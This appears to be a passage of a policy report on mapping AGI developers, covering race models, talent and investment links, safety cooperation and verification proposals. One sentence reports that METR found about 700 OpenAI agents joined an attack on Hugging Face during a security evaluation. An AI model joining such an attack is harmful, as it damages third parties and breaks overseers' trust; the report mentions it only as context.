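Some of the affiliations in the DeepSeek study look wrong. The study lists fifteen authors as currently affiliated with American institutions, including Boston Children's Hospital, a healthcare provider in Florida and the drug company Otsuka. People who had just helped to build a language model in China are unlikely to work at these places. It is more likely that OpenAlex combined the publications of different people with the same name.

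Zegart and Johnston's record of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, is even harder to believe. They put him among people whose careers had moved back and forth between China and the United States, but accounts of his life place his studies and his earlier business in China.

A single paper by a namesake at an American university, wrongly attributed to a DeepSeek author, would give that author one year in the United States. Of the 49 people with American experience, 31 had exactly one year, so such errors could have considerably inflated the number with American experience. False foreign affiliations would also have reduced the number of people recorded as never having left China, so the true share of entirely Chinese careers may be higher than 55%.

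CSET had the same difficulty with Chinese names. Checking each profile against a personal website or email address would help, but it takes time, and Zegart and Johnston gathered and analysed their data automatically.

Totals can also be wrong. The published paper and the online listing for DeepSeek's R1 model differ on nine of the authors. Zegart and Johnston report that 98% of the authors with known affiliations had at some point been at a Chinese institution, but Stanford HAI's policy brief on the same research gives 89%. The brief may have divided by all the authors instead of only those with a known affiliation, since one of the study's charts includes 222 authors, and 197 is 89% of 222.

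### Moves between countries and between companies

The largest dataset on movement tracks it by country. The Stanford HAI AI Index for 2026 uses records from Zeki, a data company that identifies people from their research, datasets and models. The Index reports 220,520 leading AI authors and inventors in the United States in 2025, more than 40 times the estimate of 5,000 researchers at the top companies.

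The United States still gained more of these people than it lost, but the net gain fell from a peak of 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025, both 12-month averages. India had the largest net loss in 2025, at 16.9, and Canada went from a strong gain around 2020 to a loss of 7.1. The net gain can fall because fewer people arrive or because more leave, so the drop alone does not show that the United States has become less attractive to newcomers.

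These figures are little use for mapping links between AI developers. They would record a Google employee who moved from Zurich to California, but not someone who left OpenAI for Anthropic and stayed in San Francisco. They also exclude talent in China, so they cannot show how much the American and Chinese companies draw on the same people.

Public evidence on moves among the leading companies is mainly news about famous individuals. Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported in June that Google DeepMind had lost two prominent researchers during a week of departures across the major laboratories. One was Noam Shazeer, who was leaving for OpenAI. He co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind modern language models, and Google had brought him back in 2024 through a deal with Character.AI that cost more than $2 billion. His case shows how much companies will spend on one researcher, but not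 how many people move or in which direction.

Venture capital firms also publish figures on hiring and retention, usually based on commercial databases of career profiles. These figures can suggest what to look for, but they are weak evidence unless the firm explains how it chose the profiles and dealt with missing ones. The firm may also own shares in the companies it is comparing.

A useful dataset would record the date and direction of each move, the person's role, and the number of moves relative to each company's size. Marking two companies as linked if anyone has worked at both would reveal almost nothing. The 12 developers that had trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP form 66 pairs, and with thousands of researchers changing jobs, most of those pairs probably share at least one former employee. Shazeer alone would link Google, Character.AI and OpenAI.

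### Shared directors and investors

Investment can connect developers that have no staff in common. An investor's influence depends on contracts that outside researchers rarely see, so the best evidence comes from competition authorities, which can demand those contracts.

In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on the partnerships that Amazon and Google had with Anthropic. They found that the investors had acquired rights to be consulted or to exercise some control. They also warned that an investor could obtain sensitive technical and business information that its competitors could not.

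Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in November 2024 that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, and in March 2025 that Microsoft could influence OpenAI's policy but did not control the company. A map that drew the same line for both investments would hide this difference. Neither line would mean that the companies had stopped competing. Google and Anthropic, for example, sell rival models.

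Shared directors should be less common among the largest developers, because American law generally prohibits one person from being a director of two competing companies. A list of directors would miss connections that this rule does not cover. For example, Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, when it gave up the seat while regulators were examining the partnership.

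### What a former employer shows about cooperation

Many founders of AI companies once worked together, and several left because they disagreed. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI after differences over its direction. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, later started a competitor, xAI, and sued OpenAI. In November 2023, Ilya Sutskever joined the OpenAI board's attempt to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. He founded Safe Superintelligence the following year.

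A network of former colleagues would put OpenAI at the centre of a closely connected group that includes all three companies. These links are at least as consistent with rivalry as with common goals, because each founder chose to start a new company rather than stay. Someone using the 2020 survey's method, however, might take them as evidence of a community with common goals.

Other departures are friendlier, and former colleagues may find it easier to contact each other in an emergency or to agree on technical terms. But departing employees are usually still bound by confidentiality agreements, and their new employers are often paying them to help overtake the old ones. Past employment shows that two people could probably reach each other, but a researcher would need current evidence, such as a jointly written paper, a contract or regular meetings, to show that their organisations cooperate.

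### The privacy cost of listing people

Fitzgerald and colleagues' list of projects mainly names founders and leaders, who have chosen a public role. Studies of staff also cover many people without such roles. Zegart and Johnston published the names of the 31 people credited on all five DeepSeek papers and described the careers of several others. Schons and colleagues had AI models judge the abilities of about 250,000 people from their LinkedIn profiles, but released only partial information about the profiles.

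Most of these people published the information themselves, but not for this purpose. Collecting it in one place helps recruiters approach them and helps foreign intelligence services choose targets. A researcher who only prepared data for one paper could be mistaken for an important member of the team.

The consequences would be more serious if governments restricted AI research. Scher and colleagues propose that an international body monitor the employment of people who have worked on restricted topics or who work in closely related areas. They cite the International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. They also want the body to keep its reports as confidential as possible.

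*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests interviewing researchers and people close to them, and using financial intelligence to detect secret hiring. Under such a system, an error like the one that seems to have placed DeepSeek authors in American hospitals could lead investigators to question the wrong person. Researchers can reduce this risk by publishing only totals for each organisation and keeping the names private, but then nobody outside can check whether they have confused two people with the same name.

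## What race models say about the number of projects and their links

Links between developers matter partly because they might affect a race in which developers cut safety work to finish first. Economists and game theorists have built mathematical models that relate the danger of such races to the number of developers, their hostility and their knowledge of one another.

### Teams, safety and enmity

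Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Their technical report later became a journal article, *Racing to the precipice* (2016). The model has five quantities:

- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability at building AI, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely.
- *µ* is the weight of capability. If it is large, a team gains little by cutting safety, because differences in capability mostly decide the race.
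- *s* is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- *e* is enmity, or how much a team minds another team's success. At 0 it does not care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 after a disaster. Its expected payoff is therefore:

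s × (its chance of winning) + (1 − e) × (the chance that another team wins and its AI works)

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing its own safety level while the others keep theirs.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth es to the team, so its expected payoff rises by εes/µ. But the team also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(en), so safety falls as the number of teams n or the enmity e rises.

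The next table gives the results for all three levels of knowledge. In it, x is a team's capability, and Δ is the leader's capability advantage over the second-best team. Safety cannot exceed 1.

| Capabilities a team knows | Equilibrium safety | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ ≥ en |
| Only its own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − µn/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
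| Everyone's | Δ/e for the leader | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ < e; otherwise the same plus (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

### Two teams and five

Suppose enmity is at its maximum (e = 1) and µ is 2. If nobody knows any capabilities, two teams choose s = 2/(1 × 2) = 1, so there is no disaster. Five teams choose s = 2/(1 × 5) = 0.4, and the probability of disaster is 60%. The formulas give these probabilities for several combinations:

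| Enmity (e) | Weight of capability (µ) | Teams | No capabilities known | Own known | All known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

In every pair of rows, the danger is higher with five teams than with two. Halving enmity or doubling the weight of capability reduces the danger wherever it is above zero. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. They think the weight of capability is harder to change, because the technology largely determines it.

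Extra teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, the probability of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. But if every team's capability is public, the same three extra teams raise the probability from 12% to 27%.

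### Why knowing more can raise the danger

In the model, teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, including their own. This is the most important result for anyone mapping AI developers, because the developers may learn from the map how they compare with each other.

When each team knows only its own capability, the level of safety it chooses depends on that capability. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, a team with a capability of 2 chooses complete safety. A team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of only 0.25, because it would otherwise have little chance of winning. If both teams are weak, the winner will have taken few precautions. If neither team had known its own capability, both would have chosen complete safety.

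When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. To overtake a leader with safety level s and a lead of Δ, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win, where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is not worthwhile if s is at most Δ/e, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With maximum enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 80%.

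Armstrong and colleagues' summary that more knowledge means more danger only partly matches their formulas. Teams that know nothing about capabilities, including their own, are always at least as safe as teams with private or public knowledge, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are both low. For two teams with e = 0.5 and µ = 1, the probability of disaster is 56% if each knows only its own capability and 42% if both know both capabilities.

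"Racing to the Precipice" describes AI researchers in 2013 as close to complete ignorance, since they knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build. That description fits today's leading developers less well, because they can compare their models on public benchmarks.

A survey could also affect the race without revealing any capabilities. In the model, every team knows how many rivals it has, and unless all capabilities are public, the equilibrium level of safety falls as that number rises. A survey that convinced teams they had a larger number of serious rivals than they thought could therefore lead them to cut safety. Listing projects that no team regards as a rival would not have this effect.

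### When luck affects who wins

The highest score always wins in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They model two states competing to build a dangerous military technology. If k₁ and k₂ are the two states' capabilities minus their safety levels, the first state wins with probability:

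exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂))

The number m is the race's "decisiveness". When m is zero, each state is equally likely to win, and as m grows, the state with the higher score becomes almost certain to win. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88% chance when m is 20.

Low decisiveness usually makes the race safer, because a state gains little by cutting safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In their main example, with enmity of 0.9 and µ of 1.44, the threshold is a decisiveness (m) of about 6. Below that level, a close rival gives the leader less reason to take risks, because a small advantage does little to settle the race.

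Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War history. In 1957 Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles. The United States believed it was behind and built its own quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's four. Accurate information might have slowed that race. But the launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, showed everyone how close the two countries were in space technology, and the United States sped up. They chose these cases to illustrate their argument, so the cases do not test it.

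In one of their extensions, the eventual loser can also conduct dangerous tests, so both sides' precautions matter. Each state then receives less of the benefit of its own precautions and takes fewer. If AI development works like this, a list of likely winners would leave out some of the developers who create danger.

A very hostile competitor that is far behind may be more dangerous than a close one with little enmity. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a state that is behind waits until it catches up before using a risky technology, provided that it is only moderately hostile or not very capable. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier version of that work in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high.

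### When developers can respond to each other

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each side chooses its safety level once, but real developers can watch their rivals and change course. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

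If that risk is low, the firms race, and they cannot sustain permanent joint restraint if they start level. If it is intermediate, both racing and restraint are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy makes restraint harder. Under its assumptions, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden for some time before it deploys them, so a firm that breaks an understanding to go slowly can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Information about a rival's capabilities helps because it lets each firm make its restraint depend on the other's, which is impossible when both choose only once. This substantially qualifies Armstrong and colleagues' warning, since leading laboratories do respond to each other and keep unreleased models.

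*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) adds some experimental evidence from a game in which paired players repeatedly chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also gave a larger immediate payoff, but added to the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

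The data supported neither the researchers' prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60% nor their prediction that a person's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. In later, exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development if their opponent had just done so. They also tended to be more careful when they were ahead, but this result is weaker because it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses.

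These players could see their opponents' choices, and they were more likely to switch to safe development when an opponent chose it. Transparency might therefore spread caution as well as recklessness, depending on what it reveals. However, the experiment leaves out the risk of a disaster for everyone, which is an important feature of the theoretical models. An unsafe player risked only a personal setback. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends the game to more than two companies, with language models as the players. Their strategies were more extreme than people's, so language models are a doubtful substitute for human decision-makers.

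*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is much more pessimistic about restraint. It argues that if a catastrophe would harm every competitor equally, that harm cancels out when a developer chooses between going first and letting someone else go first, so making the catastrophe worse would deter nobody. The argument is strongest if a rival would take the same risk anyway, and weaker if one developer's restraint leads others to slow down, as it can in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

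### What an extra laboratory adds

Two models from 2026 deal directly with the number of developers. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives rises. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that consolidation can sometimes improve welfare.

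Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much a month of delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory will accept it. He calls this amount the laboratory's hurdle, and for N identical laboratories it is:

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly an earlier finish improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain. The first term rises with N because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second term also rises with N because there are more rivals to take the prize from, even though π falls.

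| Laboratories | Hurdle per month | Computing power spent on capability research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% (the maximum allowed) | 81% |

Gan took the 75% for three laboratories from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research. He then chose the value of κ that made three laboratories race at that speed, so these percentages are not forecasts.

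The result also depends on how an extra laboratory affects the total danger. The table assumes that if every laboratory does the same share of research, the total is the same however many laboratories there are. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed amount of danger, the part of the hurdle that comes from competing for the prize is highest with three laboratories and falls after that. Each laboratory may then do less capability research as more join. The total risk still rises in Gan's calculations for one to five laboratories, but he presents this as a numerical result rather than a general law.

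Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule if they published all their capability findings immediately, because speeding up would not put any of them ahead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, public information shows teams how strong their rivals are but does not let them use the rivals' work. Real publication would have a weaker effect than Gan's immediate, full publication, because laboratories would publish late and keep some research private.

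### Races over networks

The models described so far put every developer in competition with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead places up to about 1,000 players on a network, where each one competes only with its neighbours and can copy their strategies. The two strategies are to always follow safety precautions or to always ignore them. Ignoring them is faster and cheaper but may lead to a disaster that wipes out everything the player has gained.

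The starting point was an earlier model by Han and others in which everyone interacts with everyone. In a short race for a large prize, unsafe play spreads at some levels of risk even though all players would be better off being safe. If ignoring safety makes a player 1.5 times as fast, this happens when the probability of disaster is between 33% and 78%. Below 33%, the players do better by taking the risk, and above 78%, safe play spreads by itself.

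Arranging the players on a regular grid, where each has four neighbours, hardly changes how common unsafe play is. It becomes much less common on networks with a few very well-connected players (hubs) and many poorly connected ones. In short races, the hubs tend to play more safely, and other players copy them. When Cimpeanu and colleagues made the most connected players permanently safe, safe play spread further. In long races, doing this to only the largest hub, 0.1% of the population, was usually enough to make everyone play safely. When the risk is low, however, this suppresses worthwhile innovation.

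The benefit depends on assuming that players with more connections can earn more. When the researchers divided each player's earnings by its number of neighbours, the results were close to those for a regular grid. A link in this model is also a competitive relationship through which players copy each other, so it differs from a shared employee or a joint paper. The links that Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded would be a poor test in any case, because they mostly form isolated pairs, with no hub.

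### Fitting the models to the surveys

The main difficulty in applying these models is deciding which projects count as teams. Armstrong and colleagues draw every team's capability from the same range, so a hobbyist would be as likely as DeepMind to be the strongest. Treating all 72 projects in the 2020 survey as teams gives a 97% probability of disaster when no capabilities are known, e is 1 and µ is 2. Counting only the six medium-large and large projects gives 67%. By comparison, the rise from 70 projects in 2017 to 72 in 2020 adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to the probability.

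Small hobby projects hardly count as teams in a race model, because leading developers are unlikely to cut safety for fear of losing to them. They could still matter if one made an unexpected breakthrough, or if projects that lose the race can also cause a disaster.

Shared staff could raise or lower the danger. People who have worked at two developers may trust colleagues at both, which would lower enmity. Their skills can also help a weaker developer catch up with the leader. When capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, the capability gap divided by the enmity, so halving both would leave it unchanged. Former employees may also reveal how strong their old employer is, which could make restraint easier to check or show two rivals that they are nearly level.

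In principle, investment affects enmity more predictably. A company that owns part of a rival shares in the benefit if the rival wins, so its enmity (e) towards that rival should be lower. If the rival owns nothing in return, its own enmity may not fall. Armstrong and colleagues' model can't represent this difference because it gives every team the same enmity towards every other.

Research on collective action finds that small groups do better at some tasks and large groups at others, and developers might need to do both kinds. A larger group might find it easier to fund safety research, such as a shared test, because each new member would reduce the cost to the others. But it might also find it harder to keep an agreement to slow down, since there would be more companies that could break it.

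No survey has measured most of the quantities in these models. The 2020 survey coded projects' stated goals, but these codes do not measure enmity, because a project that wants to benefit humanity may or may not mind if a rival does so first. Its safety codes do not show how much speed a project gave up for safety. Epoch AI's capability scores show that the leading developers were close together in late 2025, but nobody knows how many index points a developer could gain by cutting a given amount of safety work. Nor has anyone measured the weight of capability, the decisiveness of the race, or what each developer knows about its rivals' unreleased models.

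## Uses of the map: safety cooperation and monitoring an arms race

Race models leave open whether links between developers make a race safer, but Fitzgerald and colleagues thought that the links, goals and locations they had recorded gave developers a good chance of working together on safety. A list of projects could also serve as a baseline for noticing when a government or company starts to pursue AGI in secret.

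### The argument for cooperation

Fitzgerald and colleagues' argument has four steps:

1. Some projects share staff, parent organisations or technology, or take part in the same groups, such as the AGI Society. Their members can exchange good practice.
2. Many projects say they want to benefit humanity. If a project's leaders expect a rival's AGI to do the same, they have less reason to finish first at any cost.
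3. Most projects are in the United States or allied countries, whose governments can coordinate informally and agree on common rules.
4. Developers therefore have a lot of potential to cooperate on safety, and may be able to avoid a risky race.

The conclusion is only about potential, and the evidence for the first three steps is uneven. The survey found only ten links, and a company can easily claim a humanitarian goal. The third step has weakened since 2020. Chinese developers produced almost a third of the notable models of 2025, so rules agreed only among American allies would not cover a large part of the field.

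Published code is more direct evidence of openness than a stated goal. Of the 45 projects on Baum's list, 25 (56%) had put AGI code online, compared with seven of the 25 projects (28%) that the later search added for 2017. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest many of the new companies keep their code private for commercial reasons, which could mean the field is more competitive than Baum's list implied. Sharing code makes common rules harder to enforce, because anyone can continue the work in a country that has not adopted them.

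### What companies and their staff have done

Some early cooperation fits the argument. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a joint paper on training AI systems from human judgements. They included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The two laboratories were still doing safety research together in 2020. Contact between individual researchers probably mattered, since the laboratories had different owners and no law required them to cooperate.

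Public pressure seems more important in the case of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety research and good practice. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023, within a week of making voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, and Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI, but these links were older than the Forum and do not explain its timing. The companies also had a common interest in preventing a disaster, which could bring stricter rules for all of them. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Elon Musk's xAI did not join with them, although Musk had co-founded OpenAI.

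In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of safety tests that each had run on models the other had already released. This is one of the clearest examples of direct cooperation between rivals, and having former colleagues on both sides may have made it easier to arrange. The cooperation covered a narrow technical task and did not depend on common goals. That summer Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to its Claude models, accusing OpenAI of breaking its terms of service, but said it would still allow access for safety testing.

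In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of nearly a dozen AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". The number of signatories is about a fifth of the 5,000 researchers that Scher and colleagues estimated for the top companies, though some signatories may not have been researchers. The letter is better evidence than the survey's ten links that staff share a concern, but the number of signatures does not show how the idea spread. A researcher could test whether personal links mattered by checking whether people who had worked at two of the companies were more likely to sign than people who had worked at only one.

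Two months later, on 12 September, Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed Anthropic to accepting embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside the company. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged to do the same at OpenAI and that Musk endorsed the essay.

A common threat is a more plausible explanation for this agreement than past employment, which explains little because Amodei had left OpenAI after differences over its direction and Musk had sued it. In August METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had reported that about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation in July. Pressure from employees may also have helped, since the essay's title resembles that of their letter. The leaders were willing to make these pledges, but that does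 not show what evaluators will be able to see.

Links between staff can make relations worse. When Meta hired several OpenAI researchers in 2025 by offering them very high pay, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told colleagues that it felt like a burglary. A map of former colleagues would show those moves as new connections between the two companies.

Personal links probably helped most with the joint research and testing, where people had to trust each other with technical work. These links do not explain why companies wanted to cooperate when they did. The Forum's members and both companies in the 2025 tests are all American, so these cases cannot separate the effect of personal links from the effect of sharing a government and laws.

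### How a baseline could reveal an arms race

People proposed watching for secret AGI projects before the surveys existed. Fitzgerald and colleagues cite three authors who suggested global surveillance, and a proposal by Goertzel to have a limited AGI do the watching. A list based on public sources is much more modest. It records what is normal so that an observer can notice and investigate changes.

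| Change | What it could indicate | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A new state project | A government's bid for strategic advantage | A scientific or economic programme |
| New military funding | Development of AGI for military use | Basic research, as in most of the military links found in 2020 |
| A project stops publishing | A move into secrecy | Closure, a leader's departure or commercial caution |
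| Several experts leave for unknown employers | Recruitment to a secret project | A start-up that has not yet announced itself |

A halt in publication has revealed secret research before. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that articles on nuclear fission had disappeared from Western journals. He inferred that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a bomb programme. Flyorov could tell that articles were missing only because he knew who had been publishing and on what.

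The same signal would produce many false alarms among AGI projects. Between 2017 and 2020, 13 of the 70 known projects ended, or about four a year, and Fitzgerald and colleagues reported no evidence that any had gone secret. Large companies also withhold technical details to protect their products. A silent project would therefore deserve attention mainly if something else also changed, such as its funding or where its former staff worked.

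### A draft agreement with interviews and inspections

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement shows how governments might use such information. The agreement would stop the development of superintelligence until governments could make it safe. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and as many other countries as possible would join later.

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility.

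Limits on computing power would not be enough by themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and many more groups could afford to train it. The draft therefore restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. Governments would check for forbidden research in several ways:

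- A national agency would stay in contact with researchers and organisations working close to the restricted topics.
- American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on those topics or now worked in related areas. The researcher's own government could observe.
- The two countries would place auditors in high-risk organisations, including some that used to do AI research.
- Governments would gather intelligence, including satellite images, and pass on what they found. They would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer them asylum.
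- If there was credible evidence of dangerous work, a government could request a challenge inspection. The host country would have to give inspectors access within 24 hours of approval, and could face up to 20 such inspections a year.

Each inspection needs the consensus of the agreement's Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either country could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. The draft partly compensates for this important weakness by letting both countries run independent verification efforts with full access to the agreement's records. Its creators also acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

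A public list could help the national agencies decide whom to contact. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to notice most large secret efforts, because these would involve many researchers and chips. They worry more about small groups exploring other approaches to AI on ordinary hardware. The 2020 survey includes many groups of this kind, such as NARS and OpenCog, which a list of large training runs would omit. The draft would allow restrictions on brain-inspired AI and other alternatives to machine learning if they become dangerous.

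Governments could also compare a public list with official declarations. If a country's declaration omitted a developer on the list, other governments could ask why without revealing their own intelligence. However, the list could not prove that a declaration was complete, because a project that had always been secret would be missing from both.

### Official tracking and the US–China talks

No US agency is publicly known to keep a list of other countries' AGI projects. The closest official work evaluates individual models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for assessments of the security risks of leading Chinese models. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, found that by June 2026 the Department of Commerce had published only three assessments, each weeks or months after the model's release.

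Remler, of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, wants the department to publish an assessment within 72 hours of a model's release. He also recommends a public report on China's AI industry every six months and monthly meetings with allies to share information. The six-monthly report would be the closest thing to an official map. Remler's own assessment covers seven developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu. He chose them because they were China's leading AI developers, not because they had declared AGI as their aim. A report limited to them would miss state institutes and small research groups.

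The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI risks directly. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) described talks held alongside trade negotiations in September as "candid, in-depth and constructive", which reveals little about what was discussed. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported later that month that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

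The plans had become more specific by 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in control. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents.

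Scher and colleagues describe stages leading to their agreement, and these plans resemble parts of the early ones. The second stage includes secure communication between officials and yearly confidential disclosures of each country's most consequential AI systems, the hardware they use and the location of the data centres. It also requires advance notice of large training runs. Bessent mentioned no such disclosures or notice. An alert channel would help after an accident, but neither government would learn from it what the other was building. Trump's position could also limit further steps, since he had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

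### Objections and replies

A list based on public sources will miss most classified military work, and Fitzgerald and colleagues themselves call for vigilance about it. Critics can object that secret projects matter most, but the companies with the most capable known models advertise their work, and a race among them could be dangerous even if nobody else was trying to build AGI. Knowing the public projects also makes it easier to search for hidden ones, because an analyst can concentrate on the chips and researchers that do not belong to any known organisation.

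Lists also go out of date quickly. Three years passed between the two surveys, but the most capable model now keeps its lead for a median of about seven weeks. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, argue that annual assessments would be too slow if AI acquired transformative abilities in the late 2020s, and recommend following several indicators in real time. In the report, published by the research organisation RAND, they acknowledge that language models did most of the drafting under human direction. Their recommendation is an untested judgement, but it is sensible for capabilities. Other facts, such as the country where a university laboratory is based, change more slowly, so checking them every few weeks would waste effort.

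A count can make a race seem more intense than it is, and in some race models, developers cut back on safety when they believe they have more rivals. Remler objects to the language of an AI race because he thinks ranking countries encourages complacency when the American lead grows and defeatism when it shrinks. He prefers instead to assess in absolute terms what Chinese systems can do. Even without a ranking, regular official reports on the dangers of one country's AI could increase hostility.

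If a list of AGI projects separates large developers from hobby projects, and new projects from newly discovered ones, readers are less likely to think the race is speeding up when only the search has improved. An accurate list can also correct exaggerated fears, for example by showing how few known projects have military links.

The risk to individuals is harder to justify, because a list of staff could help spies and recruiters as well as safety researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse a system for tracking researchers, but argue that uncontrolled development of superintelligence could concentrate power far more, and that narrow legal powers and international oversight would limit abuse. Their argument depends on how dangerous they think superintelligence is, and it does not justify publishing staff names. A public list can serve most of its purposes by naming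 only organisations and their leaders. If its maintainers also keep records of other staff, they can keep those records private and let independent auditors check them for mistaken identities.

### What a maintained list would need

A new list could correct many of the surveys' known faults. The standards in this table are suggestions based on those faults, and nobody has tested them together.

| Feature | Possible standard | Problem it would address |
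|---|---|---|
| Update interval | A full search every six months, and major changes within days | The surveys were three years apart |
| Languages | English and Chinese first, then Japanese, Korean and Russian | The surveys searched mainly in English |
| Capability data | Test results and compute estimates, with their uncertainty | Staff size is a poor guide to ability |
| Filings | Public registers, with controlled access to confidential reports | Developers publish fewer details |
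| Archive | Dated copies of all search results | Nobody in 2020 could search Crunchbase as it stood in 2017 |
| Coding | Two people independently code a sample of entries | Nobody knows how reliable the original coding was |

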